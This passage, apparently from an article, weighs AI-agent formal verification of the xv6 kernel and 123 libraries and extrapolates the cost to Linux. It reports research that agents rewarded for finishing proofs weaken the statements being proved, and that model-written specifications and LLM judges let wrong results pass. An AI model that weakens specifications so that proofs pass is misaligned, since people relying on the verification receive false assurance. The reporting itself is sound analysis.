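Anthropic presents the 123 libraries as evidence that verification no longer takes years of expert effort. Linux has about 45 million lines of code, some 6,800 times as many as xv6. As a rough estimate, verifying it at the xv6 rate per line would take agents about 14.6 million hours and 10.8 billion lines of proof. A thousand agents running at once would finish in under two years.

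The same calculation also gives 41 million prompts from people, which even at one a minute would take more than 300 working years of decisions about specifications and invariants. Both figures could be far too high, since better models need less help and much of the groundwork for xv6 is reusable. They could also be too low, because Linux has thousands of drivers for devices that nobody has formally described, and its internal interfaces keep changing.

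Tolmach and Klaus argue that the bottleneck has moved from proofs to specifications and models, and the xv6 project supports this claim. They also argue that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement being proved. They cite an agent whose Lean versions of graduate-level mathematical statements compiled 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5%. In another study they cite, some Verus specifications written by language models accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and language models acting as judges missed a quarter of the failures. Having a second model review a specification therefore helps but does not guarantee that it is right.

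According to Keles, people now ask what they can prove about a program, rather than how to prove something about it. For the 123 libraries, the property to prove fits in one sentence. For xv6, two experts spent much of 102 days working out what to prove, even with agents writing the proofs.

It is not clear how long people will have to do this work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used Claude Fable to direct the larger changes and gave individual proofs to Opus and Sonnet, which are cheaper and less capable. They report that the more capable agents did well at keeping specifications meaningful, so the weakness may shrink as models improve. But the evidence so far comes from a project in which two people knew the kernel well enough to recognise a bad specification.
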